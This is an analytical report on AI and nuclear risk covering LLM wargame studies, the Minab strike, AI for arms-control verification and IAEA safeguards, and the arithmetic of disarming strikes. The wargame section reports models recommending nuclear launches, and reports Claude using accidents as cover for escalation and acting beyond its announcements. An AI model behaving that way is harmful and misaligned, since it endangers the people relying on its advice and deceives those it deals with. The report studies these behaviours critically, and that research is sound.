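The figure for nuclear use may be too high. Payne gave each option a score and counted anything from 450 upwards as tactical use. But a threat of strategic attack scored 850 and a final warning 950, so a model that made either threat without firing a nuclear weapon would have counted as having used one. In one game, Claude described such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". Payne nevertheless writes in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that almost all the games involved battlefield nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately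 once, and in the other two cases an accident turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to escalate. It reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. If the deadline explains much of it, a model that passed a safety test without a time limit could still give dangerous advice in a real crisis, when leaders are most likely to be short of time.

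Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in 21 games. When one side took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

Some of this aggression came from the rules. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. All-out war destroyed both sides only if both chose it in the same turn. In reality, a state that launched such an attack would expect the survivors to retaliate. A human player who wanted to win Payne's game might have escalated too, but there were no human players for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the behaviour is specific to language models.

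The games provide more direct evidence on two of the hopeful mechanisms. A model that role-plays an opponent to advise a leader has to predict what the opponent will do, and these models did so fairly well until the opponent changed its behaviour. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic attack and won. In another, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat.

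The accidents tested communication, because a government that has escalated by mistake has a strong interest in convincing the other side that it was a mistake. In several games, Claude reasoned that its accident could serve as cover for deliberate escalation. Claude's actions reliably matched its announcements while the stakes were low, but it went further than announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its more escalatory moves. An adviser that recommended such tactics in a real crisis would make its government's reassurances harder to believe, though the tactics may be clever play in a game with a winner.

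### How much the answer depends on the question

Jensen and colleagues tested advice on a much larger scale, collecting 380,560 responses from eight models across all the topics in their benchmark. Of its 151 scenarios, 76 concern escalation. In these, the models recommend what a nuclear-armed state should do in a crisis, choosing from five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. The researchers varied which country was being advised and added details to some versions, such as that the state's survival was at stake.

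The models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 per cent of the escalation responses. ERNIE had the lowest rate and GLM the highest, and both were developed in China. Nearly all of these responses were threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 per cent of each model's responses, and Claude made none.

Inconsistency may be a bigger problem for advisers than aggression. When asked the same question five times, the models changed their answer at least once on more than half of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent of the prompts, they switched between a nuclear option and a non-nuclear one, and DeepSeek did so on 42 per cent. A staff officer who asked once and passed on the answer would not know that the same model might recommend the opposite if asked again. Asking many times and reporting the spread would reveal this, but it would take time and give the leader a less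 comforting answer.

The advice also depended on which country the models were advising. They chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of responses for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because some states do have policies of threatening nuclear use early. Adding sentences about national survival and nuclear strikes raised the rate by up to 8 percentage points for some models and had little effect on others.

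In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models. Each advised a state on the last move of a board game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. A nuclear launch always guaranteed victory, and the instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. In one version, the state was certain to win even without launching. With English prompts, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 runs of that version, Gemini Pro 3.1 in 53 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

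When Touchent wrote the prompt in Japanese, the launch rate fell to 13 per cent for Gemini Pro 3.1 and to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do all its analysis in English had an even larger effect, raising its rate from 40 to 93 per cent, although the prompt was already in English. When it was told to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt, the rate was 37 per cent. A military could change the advice unintentionally by adding such a harmless-looking instruction.

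GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so its results show how much the set-up matters.

| Task for GPT-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|
| Lead a state in a crisis with no deadline (Payne) | Reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of games |
| Lead a state in a crisis with a deadline (Payne) | Reached it in 100% of games |
| Advise on one move when a launch always wins (Touchent, in English) | Recommended a launch in 100% of runs |
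| Choose among five responses to a realistic crisis (Jensen and colleagues) | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of responses |

Whether GPT-5.2 acts like a hawk depends on the situation. In Payne's games without a deadline, it usually chose restraint even though the rules rewarded escalation, and it lost all of those games to the other models. It escalated readily when there was a deadline or when a launch guaranteed victory. Developers have since released more capable models, which may behave differently. A military would also add its own instructions, documents and tools to a model, and Jensen and colleagues argue that each such system needs its own tests.

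### What nobody has tested

None of these models advised a person. Payne's models played the leaders, and although Touchent collected recommendations from models, as did Jensen and colleagues, nobody received them. Panda and Reddie argue that games among language models produce data about language models and reveal little about how humans would behave in a nuclear crisis. There is some evidence that models and humans behave differently. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

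The experiments with people have the opposite gap, because their AI was a script. In the Petrov-like survey, it was wrong in the case that counted, and in the aircraft task, it was right or wrong at random, so neither study could test whether a good adviser improves decisions.

Whether AI advice helps depends heavily on how often leaders would be wrong without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI adviser is right 90 per cent of the time. When it is right, it corrects half of leaders' mistakes, and when it is wrong, it misleads a fifth of the leaders who would otherwise have been right. Suppose also that the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the leader is wrong.

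| Per 100 decisions | Leaders alone make 20 mistakes | Leaders alone make 1 mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the advice corrects | 9 | 0.45 |
| Mistakes the advice causes | 1.6 | 1.98 |
| Mistakes that remain | 12.6 | 2.5 |

The same adviser cuts mistakes by more than a third in the first case and more than doubles them in the second. Judging false alarms probably resembles the second case, since American officers didn't pass any of the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 on to the president. Judging a rival's intentions may be closer to the first. In October 1962, most of Kennedy's advisers favoured air strikes without knowing that nuclear warheads were in Cuba. AI advice could therefore help more with interpreting a rival's intentions than with confirming an attack, but it's harder to know whether an interpretation is right.

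### The case for AI as one adviser among several

Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, opposes giving AI any authority over nuclear weapons but wants American planners to use it to anticipate a rival's reactions. In his example, the United States considers destroying a Chinese naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. An AI model of China's leaders might give a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this forecast as one input among several. Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict such reactions better than humans.

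It is hard to test whether a model can forecast nuclear use accurately. Checking a 12 per cent forecast would take dozens of similar attacks on nuclear-armed states, and no such record exists. Developers could test the model on ordinary crises, but a rival that had been cautious in all of them might still act differently when facing defeat, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games. Human advisers' forecasts are also hard to check, and vague words like "unlikely" often obscure this. A commander who is given a number can more easily ask where it came from, if there is time.

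In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay proposes using AI to map the many ways a crisis could develop, rather than to predict its course. Leaders could then see where escalation tends to run out of control and where they might contain it. Keay ran hundreds of simulations of future wars, including one between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. States tended to turn to nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the regional war, well before their survival was at stake. Nuclear use usually remained limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or bargaining after severe damage.

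Keay reports that exercises with human players led to similar conclusions. But the material Keay gave the model included lessons from wargames, which weakens this support. We also can't infer the chance that a real war would stay limited from the number of simulated wars that did. A leader who made that inference might become more willing to risk a small nuclear strike.

Even so, mapping possible crises in advance avoids several of the problems with live advice. Planners can run a model many times, reword the prompt, compare the model with others and ask experts to look for mistakes. Panda and Reddie see a similar role in wargames, where a model could help human players think through an adversary's likely responses. If its output includes a possibility nobody had considered, the players can spend a day discussing it, which a president with ten minutes to decide could not do.

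### The school strike in Minab

Conventional war already provides evidence of what happens when AI speeds up decisions about whom to attack. In the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, the US military used the Maven Smart System to combine data from many sources and help identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Agahi puts the deaths at more than 150, including at least 123 children, and considers the strike an example of relying on AI-generated assessments without adequately checking the intelligence behind them.

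The cause is still disputed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

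These explanations have different implications for nuclear decisions. If the intelligence was out of date, a human analyst using the same records might have made the same mistake, and the remedy is better records. If officers ignored warnings, it was a failure of command. If they trusted the software too much, Minab would be a real case of automation bias among trained soldiers, and the West Point results would be less reassuring. More than one explanation may be true. We also don't know how many mistakes the military would have made without AI, though it would probably have attacked fewer targets.

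Commanders used much of the time that Maven saved to attack more targets sooner, which is what they wanted from the system in an air campaign. With its help, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how much attention each target got. A nuclear command that wanted its leader to have more time to think would have to make that a rule before a crisis, for example by keeping the response deadline the same when the briefing arrived early.

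## Whether AI can verify arms control and strengthen safeguards

Arms control verification, or checking that states keep their agreements, is one of the safer uses of AI because there is more time to catch mistakes. An analyst checking whether a rival has built new missile silos usually has weeks, while a leader taking an AI's advice in a nuclear crisis may have minutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, lists verification support among the lower-risk uses that governments could prioritise, as long as they keep the software from spreading into more sensitive decisions.

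| Task | What AI would do | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Counting launchers | Detect and classify aircraft and vehicles in satellite images | Demonstration |
| Reviewing camera footage at nuclear plants | Pick out the moments that inspectors need to see | In use |
| Finding undeclared nuclear sites | Flag suspicious images, purchases and publications | Helps analysts; experimental as an automatic detector |
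| Separating nuclear tests from earthquakes | Classify seismic and other signals | In use |
| Confirming that a warhead is real | Compare radiation measurements with a reference | Research; no treaty has required it |

Camera review and the search for undeclared sites are part of safeguards, the inspections and monitoring the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The other tasks are for verifying compliance with treaties that limit weapons or ban nuclear tests.

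### What ended with New START

New START, the last treaty that limited US and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country up to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, with up to 1,550 warheads. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and on some the inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads (Morić and Korda 2025, *Inspections without Inspectors*). The two governments also exchanged data twice a year and told each other when they moved weapons, sometimes several times a day (CISAC, *Resuming New START inspections must be a critical goal*).

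Most of this had stopped before the treaty expired. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States responded with similar measures. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that talks on a replacement still had not begun in September 2026. A separate 1988 agreement, under which the two countries notify each other of ballistic missile launches, was still working in late 2025.

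### How verification could make war less likely

The United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if the country could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. Five hidden warheads would hardly matter to a country that could retaliate with hundreds, but a thousand hidden warheads might, because they could threaten its retaliatory forces.

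Governments that can't rule out a large violation tend to plan for one. Suppose American intelligence can only estimate that Russia has deployed between 1,500 and 2,500 warheads. A cautious planner prepares for 2,500, Russia sees the preparations and adds warheads, and both end up with larger forces than either wanted. Morić and Korda warn that without a treaty the two countries could double their deployed warheads in a few years. Larger arsenals can make a government fear that its rival is preparing to destroy its weapons in a first strike, and verification can reduce that fear. Notifications also help in a crisis, when an unannounced convoy of missile launchers looks more threatening than one on a declared exercise.

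Better verification affects the risk of nuclear war indirectly, and nobody has measured the effect. The Cold War suggests that it is also limited. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty in 1979 and observed its limits until 1986, although the US Senate never ratified it. The false alarms of November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983 all happened during that period. A faulty chip or a reflection off clouds can cause a false alarm whether or not each side knows how many missiles the other has. AI that improved verification would therefore mainly reduce the risk of a deliberate first strike or an escalating crisis, and it would do so over years.

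### What satellites can replace

Russia objects above all to inspectors on its bases, so Morić and Korda propose an agreement without them. States already watch each other with their own satellites and other intelligence, which treaties call national technical means. Under the proposal, the inspected country would also help, and might open a silo or uncover the front of a missile while a satellite passed overhead.

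| What New START provided | Whether remote sensing could replace it |
|---|---|
| Counts of silos, submarines and bombers | Largely |
| Counts of mobile launchers | Only if the host displays them |
| Checks on whether a launcher holds a missile | Probably, with the sharpest satellites and open doors |
| Counts of warheads on a missile | An upper limit only, if the host uncovers them |
| Data exchanges and notifications | No |
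| A commission to settle disputes | No |
| A promise not to interfere with satellites | No; remote sensing depends on it |

Silos are the easiest to count. A Minuteman silo is about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres wide, so digging one produces about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In 2021, teams of independent analysts found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. It is harder to see whether a silo contains a missile. Commercial satellites can show details of about 30 centimetres, and in one such image of open submarine tubes, the shapes inside could be missile canisters or water seals. American spy satellites can show details of 10 centimetres or less, which would probably be enough to identify a missile in good weather, unless the host had put a decoy inside.

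AI plays a fairly small part in the proposal. In a demonstration using radar images of Russia's Dyagilevo air base, an algorithm detected and classified aircraft. Satellites can take such images at night and through cloud. Morić and Korda suggest that similar software could count bombers and then direct a higher-resolution optical satellite to read a code painted on each one. They give no error rate for the algorithm. People could count a few hundred launchers at known bases without AI, so it would mainly help if satellites delivered new images every few hours.

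Remote checks might be more frequent than inspections, because they disturb a base less. Suppose a country secretly adds warheads to one in ten of its missiles. Ten random checks a year would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one, and 50 checks would have a more than 99 per cent chance. However, a warhead looks the same as a decoy from orbit. A satellite could show that a missile carries no more than four warheads, which is enough to enforce a limit, but it could not show that any of the four is real.

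New START also left out warheads in storage and shorter-range weapons, of which Russia has 1,000 to 2,000. Morić and Korda propose monitoring the storage sites by comparing radar images from successive satellite passes, which can reveal ground changes of a few millimetres. AI could alert analysts to the tracks of an undeclared convoy, and heavy chains laid across the access roads would make those tracks easier to detect. Current satellites would probably still miss a transfer of a few weapons.

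Morić and Korda cite a US assessment from January 2025 as evidence that remote monitoring works. Nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. The assessment shows that American officials trusted their satellites and other intelligence to detect a large violation, but not that they would have detected one, since there apparently was none.

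American officials also thought satellites worked better alongside a treaty. Before the Senate approved New START in 2010, General Kevin Chilton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued that without it the United States would lose any "transparency or right to inspect" Russia's forces, in remarks collected by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Michael Krepon, writing for the Stimson Center during the same debate, added that monitoring satellites were more likely to become targets without treaties to protect them. AI could not count launchers in satellite images if the satellites taking them were blinded.

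### Reviewing camera footage

The best-documented use of AI in verification is at civilian nuclear plants. The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The cameras record what happens between inspections, such as someone moving a container of spent fuel without declaring it. Inspectors must then review the footage, most of which shows nothing of interest.

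The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, has developed a tool that selects the periods worth watching. In an example from its *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool cut the number of events that needed close review over six months from 700 to 11. Inspectors from Euratom, which runs the European Union's own safeguards, are now introducing it at nuclear installations across the EU.

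*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a vision model already trained on general images turns each surveillance picture into a set of features. A small classifier then uses those features to flag pictures that show something relevant. Inspectors train a separate classifier for each camera and area of interest, because plants differ too much for one to suit them all. To save labour, the software selects the most useful training images for inspectors to label, then applies their labels to similar ones.

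The IAEA has its own software of this kind. By June 2025 it had authorised deep-learning review at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency also plans to add the European tool to its review system. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026), from a US government laboratory, applies general-purpose image models to the same footage, which might avoid the need to train a classifier for every camera.

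The Joint Research Centre says its tool still finds everything that matters. As with the Space Force's missile filter, a test without misses is weak evidence unless it included many relevant events. Even if all 11 events in the example were relevant and the tool missed none, that result alone would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 24 per cent. The validation at the inspectorates presumably covered more than one such example.

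A state that wanted to steal material would also try to make the theft look routine. Inspectors could watch a random selection of the events that the tool rejects, but watching 50 out of 689 would give them only a 7 per cent chance of seeing any particular one. If the theft took ten separate movements, they would have about a 53 per cent chance of seeing at least one. However, the IAEA doesn't rely on cameras alone. In 2025 it also verified more than 24,000 seals and collected nearly 1,000 samples, so a state that fooled the software would still have to explain a broken seal or missing material.

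Spent nuclear fuel in a cooling pond gives off gamma rays and a faint blue glow, which AI can use to check that nobody has replaced the fuel with a dummy. Sokolov (2021), in *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*, reported that AI was sometimes as accurate as traditional instruments at this task, but not accurate enough to use autonomously. He said video review had the same problems with accuracy and false alarms.

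### Searching a million images

Cameras cover only the places a state has declared. To find a secret enrichment plant, analysts have to search satellite images of a whole country, where nearly everything is harmless. Suppose software scans a million image tiles of one square kilometre each, an area about the size of Egypt, and ten of them contain undeclared nuclear sites. The software flags nine in ten of the real sites and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless tiles.

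| | Tiles with a site | Harmless tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9 | about 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 998,990 |

The software finds nine of the ten sites, but fewer than one in 100 of its leads is real. Analysts could dismiss many of the false ones at a glance. Ordering a new image for every lead, however, would add more than a third to the 2,800 commercial images that the IAEA acquired in 2025. Visiting every location would add about a third to the nearly 3,000 field verifications it made that year. The agency has about 275 inspectors, according to an undated IAEA bulletin.

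Narrowing the search can help as much as greatly improving the software. If trade records or other intelligence reduced the million tiles to 10,000 that still contained all ten sites, the same software would produce 9 real leads and about 10 false ones. Getting that result from the full million would require a specificity of 99.999 per cent, with a hundredth as many false reports. The IAEA already uses machine learning to collect and sort public information, so AI may contribute more by choosing where to look than by searching every tile.

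The assumed 90 and 99.9 per cent are also generous for a task with so few known examples to learn from. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* reports that systems combining AI with thermal images have shown early promise, but that states' efforts to hide nuclear activity make automatic detection difficult. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* reports that experts who met at the agency in January 2025 advised it to develop its own tests for satellite software under the conditions the software would face in safeguards work.

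Even with good software, inspectors usually have to visit a site to settle questions about it. Starting in 2019, the IAEA found man-made uranium particles, which no satellite could have detected, at three undeclared locations in Iran that it was able to visit. The agency has less access elsewhere. As of June 2025, 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had not brought into force the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader rights to visit undeclared locations.

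A state can also withdraw access it once allowed, and a war can end that access. The IAEA stopped all verification on the ground in Iran in February 2026, according to its director general's statement of June 2026. Inspectors had been unable to check Iran's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year, according to a 2026 IAEA Board document. The agency knew that this material existed and roughly how much there was, but it didn't have permission to go and measure it.

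### Nuclear tests and real warheads

An underground explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake happens when blocks of rock slide past each other. Earthquakes therefore tend to produce stronger sideways shaking than explosions do, relative to their first, compressive waves. Seismologists used this difference to tell the two apart long before machine learning. The organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty now uses machine learning to help with this task. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, the organisation combines seismic data with low-frequency sound, underwater sound and traces of radioactive material.

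Nuclear tests are so rare that even accurate software could raise more false alarms than real ones. If it examined 20,000 earthquakes a year and mistook one in 1,000 for an explosion, it would report 20 false explosions. Seismic data also can't distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size. Radioactive gas can show that an explosion was nuclear, but it may take days to reach a sensor, and a well-sealed test may release very little. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would let inspectors look for evidence on the ground, but it has not entered into force. AI could help states agree sooner on which events deserve attention, but proving that one was a nuclear test may still require an on-site inspection.

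Confirming that a warhead is real is a different problem, because the host country will not let inspectors see how the warhead works. Under New START, inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear. To confirm that an object is a warhead, they could compare its radiation with that of a warhead they already trust. Software might make the comparison and display only "match" or "no match". The inspectors would worry that the host had rigged the software to approve fakes, and the host would worry that the software secretly stored the warhead's design.

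A learned model makes both worries worse, since its parameters are hard to inspect and may retain details of its training data. Physicists have proposed a method that avoids recording the design. The host preloads the detectors with the inverse of the pattern that a genuine warhead should produce. When inspectors then measure a genuine warhead, every detector shows the same count, which reveals nothing about the design. A fake produces uneven counts. The method relies on physics that both sides can check, so AI can add little except in designing and testing the equipment.

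### Whether concealment will improve as fast

AI can also help a state hide something. It could suggest where to place a building so that it looks like an ordinary factory, or generate false documents and satellite images. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog model this as a race between concealment and detection. They give detection a starting score of 50 and concealment 20, to reflect the common view that detectors are ahead. The scores are abstract, so the gap matters less than how fast each side improves. If, for illustration, concealment improved by 20 per cent a year and detection by 5 per cent, concealment would overtake detection in about seven years.

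They expect commercial AI to improve concealment steadily, while detection improves in jumps, often after a crisis. The Additional Protocol, for example, followed the discovery in 1991 that inspectors had largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Before agencies can use new software, they also have to validate it and protect confidential data, while a state with a secret programme has fewer such constraints.

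Missile silos and uranium enrichment plants remain hard to hide, even with better software, because a silo requires a large hole and an enrichment plant needs equipment and power. A forger could produce one convincing picture of an empty field, but inspectors could ask several companies for radar and optical images from different days, and the forger would have to alter them all consistently. Cameras can also digitally sign each image so that inspectors can detect later changes. Inspectors have less of an advantage in detecting the last steps of making a bomb, which can take place in a small laboratory.

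### Whether an accused state would accept the result

If a neural network classifies a factory as a weapons plant, the government concerned can ask what the classification is based on, and often nobody can explain it. Partly for this reason, the experts at the IAEA's workshop concluded that AI can't replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. They also suggested that smaller, more transparent models sometimes perform better on specific tasks.

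A model's opacity is a serious problem if its output is the evidence, but it matters less if the model only tells analysts where to look. Anyone could examine the pictures of China's new silos, for example, regardless of how analysts had found the site. Morić and Korda favour commercial images because governments can publish them for others to check without revealing what their spy satellites can do. Opacity is still a problem when a model does not flag something, because nobody then looks at the evidence. A government determined to reject a finding can do so even if no AI was involved.

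### When counting weapons helps to target them

Monitoring precise enough to count a country's missiles may also help an enemy destroy them. This changes little for silos, because they can't move and Russia and the United States gave each other the coordinates of their missile bases under New START. Submarines are visible in port but hide once they leave. The risk is greatest for mobile launchers, which survive only if the enemy doesn't know where they are.

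Morić and Korda therefore suggest counting mobile launchers only while they are at their bases. The host country would put markings on the launchers that satellites could read, then remove or cover the markings when the launchers went on patrol. This would let satellites count the launchers without tracking them on patrol. China, which has a smaller arsenal and a tradition of secrecy, might still consider this a bad deal.

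AI makes the bargain worse in one respect, because every launcher displayed for counting would give the other side a labelled picture of what to look for later. A hundred such displays a year, from different angles and in different seasons, would make a useful training set for software that searches for launchers in a war. The parties could reduce the problem by limiting the resolution of the images or by giving them to a neutral body that reported only totals, but neither side could stop the other's satellites from observing the displays. However, attacking launchers requires finding them in real time, which takes much more than recognising them in a picture.

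### Why politics may be the tighter limit

If weak verification were the main obstacle to a new treaty, better AI and satellites might remove it. Morić and Korda believe that an agreement without inspectors would be easier to negotiate. Their argument has some force, since President Putin, when he suspended New START, complained about American attempts to gain access to Russia's nuclear facilities. But a military that refuses to admit foreign inspectors may also object to opening its silos for satellites on request.

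The events around the treaty's expiry suggest that problems with verification did not prevent an agreement. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington wanted a better deal that included China. Better satellites or software would not have settled whether China should take part. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months, but they saw little agreement on what should follow.

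By November 2026 there were two signs of movement toward arms control, both reported by Russian state media. The US ambassador to NATO thought a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026) reported that Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. If new limits followed, AI could make them cheaper to monitor, especially with more than two countries to watch. Lasting limits would also let each country learn the others' routines, which would make later violations easier to spot.

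Cooperation on safeguards may be easier to start. Alvira (2025), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, finds that discussion of AI at Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings has been vague, and expects states to resist talks on the use of AI in nuclear command. She proposes beginning with AI that supports the IAEA, where governments have less to hide from one another. The European Commission and the IAEA are already cooperating on software that reviews camera footage, which did not require a new treaty.

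## Whether AI makes retaliatory forces easier to find and disable

Software that counts missile launchers for a treaty could also help an enemy find and destroy them in a war. This danger grows as the AI gets better, unlike the danger of false alarms, which comes mostly from AI that makes mistakes.

### Why states hide their weapons

In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017) argue that nuclear weapons are losing their protection against a first strike. They say that more accurate weapons are making silos vulnerable, better sensors are making hidden weapons easier to find, and smaller arsenals since the Cold War leave fewer weapons that could survive an attack.

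In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. Lieber and Press put the chance at about 90 per cent by 2017. One warhead aimed at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 intact in 1985 and about 20 in 2017. At the 2017 rate, two warheads per silo would leave about two silos intact, if the warheads failed independently.

That improvement came from better navigation and guidance. AI matters more for weapons that survive by hiding, mainly missiles on trucks and in submarines. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition struggled badly to find Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press point out that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster. They add that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. So concealment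 has failed before without AI, and no nuclear war followed, although the Soviet Union also had many missiles on land.

Critics replied in a 2018 letter, available from the American Physical Society, that Lieber and Press had not compared progress in finding weapons with progress in hiding them. Sensor networks may also become more vulnerable to jamming and to attacks on satellites. The same objection applies to most predictions about AI, which tend to describe what a country could find if its rival did nothing new to hide its weapons.

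### Tracking a launcher on the move

AI could help find launchers by scanning radar images for vehicles of the right shape, matching a sighting with a radio signal from the same place, and estimating where the vehicle went after the satellite passed. Horowitz accepts that drones, together with algorithms that combine data from many sources, might track launchers in near real time.

But he argues that knowing where a launcher is at one moment is not enough, because it will move while the attacker sends the location to its forces, fires a weapon and waits for it to arrive. A truck that drives at 50 kilometres an hour during a missile's 30-minute flight could end up anywhere within 25 kilometres, an area of almost 2,000 square kilometres. If each warhead destroyed launchers within 3 kilometres, the attacker would need about 70 warheads to cover that area. With a 10-minute flight, it would need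 about eight.

AI could reduce the number of warheads needed to destroy mobile launchers by predicting which road a launcher would take, or by sending new coordinates to a weapon in flight. Horowitz thinks this puts a lot of faith in uncertain technologies, especially when the other side is trying to hide its launchers. If the software could not tell 100 launchers from 400 decoys, the attacker would need five times as many warheads.

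Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, notes, however, that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at their bases in peacetime. An attacker that achieved complete surprise would only need to aim at the bases. AI tracking would matter most after the launchers had dispersed, probably in a crisis, when both governments already fear an attack.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

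An attacker has to destroy every launcher to escape retaliation. If the chance of destroying each launcher is p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all n launchers is p^n.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 10 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 90% |
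| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

Even a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher is hard to reach, because the attacker has to find the launcher, track it, get a weapon there in time and destroy it. If each of these four steps works 99 per cent of the time, the attacker has about a 96 per cent chance of destroying a given launcher and less than a 2 per cent chance of destroying all 100. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100, each step would have to work about 99.97 per cent of the time. AI might bring finding and tracking close to that level, but it would help less with getting a weapon there in time and destroying the launcher.

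The outcomes would not really be independent, because a single tracking network would follow all the launchers, using the same software in the same weather. Suppose there are 100 launchers and the network usually gives a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one, but one time in ten it works badly and the chance falls to 91 per cent. The average is still about 99 per cent, but the chance that no launcher survives is about 81 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if the outcomes were independent. This is because the failures are concentrated in the few cases when the network works badly, in which about nine launchers survive.

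Correlated failures therefore make complete success more likely, but they also make a failure worse, and the attacker would not know in advance which outcome it would get. As with missile-warning filters, showing that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and no state can practise on a rival's real launchers while their crews are hiding from a real attack.

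Even one surviving launcher may be enough to deter an attack. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school that expects even a vulnerable arsenal to deter strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 63 per cent chance that at least one survived. The attacker would also have to find the rival's submarines, though it might count on missile defences to stop any remaining weapons.

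This reasoning is most convincing when the alternative to attacking is peace. A leader who believes a rival is about to strike anyway may instead compare an attack from 100 launchers with retaliation from the five that would survive a first strike. Attacking first could then look like the lesser disaster. AI could therefore make a crisis more dangerous without making a perfect first strike possible.

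### Whether the oceans will become transparent

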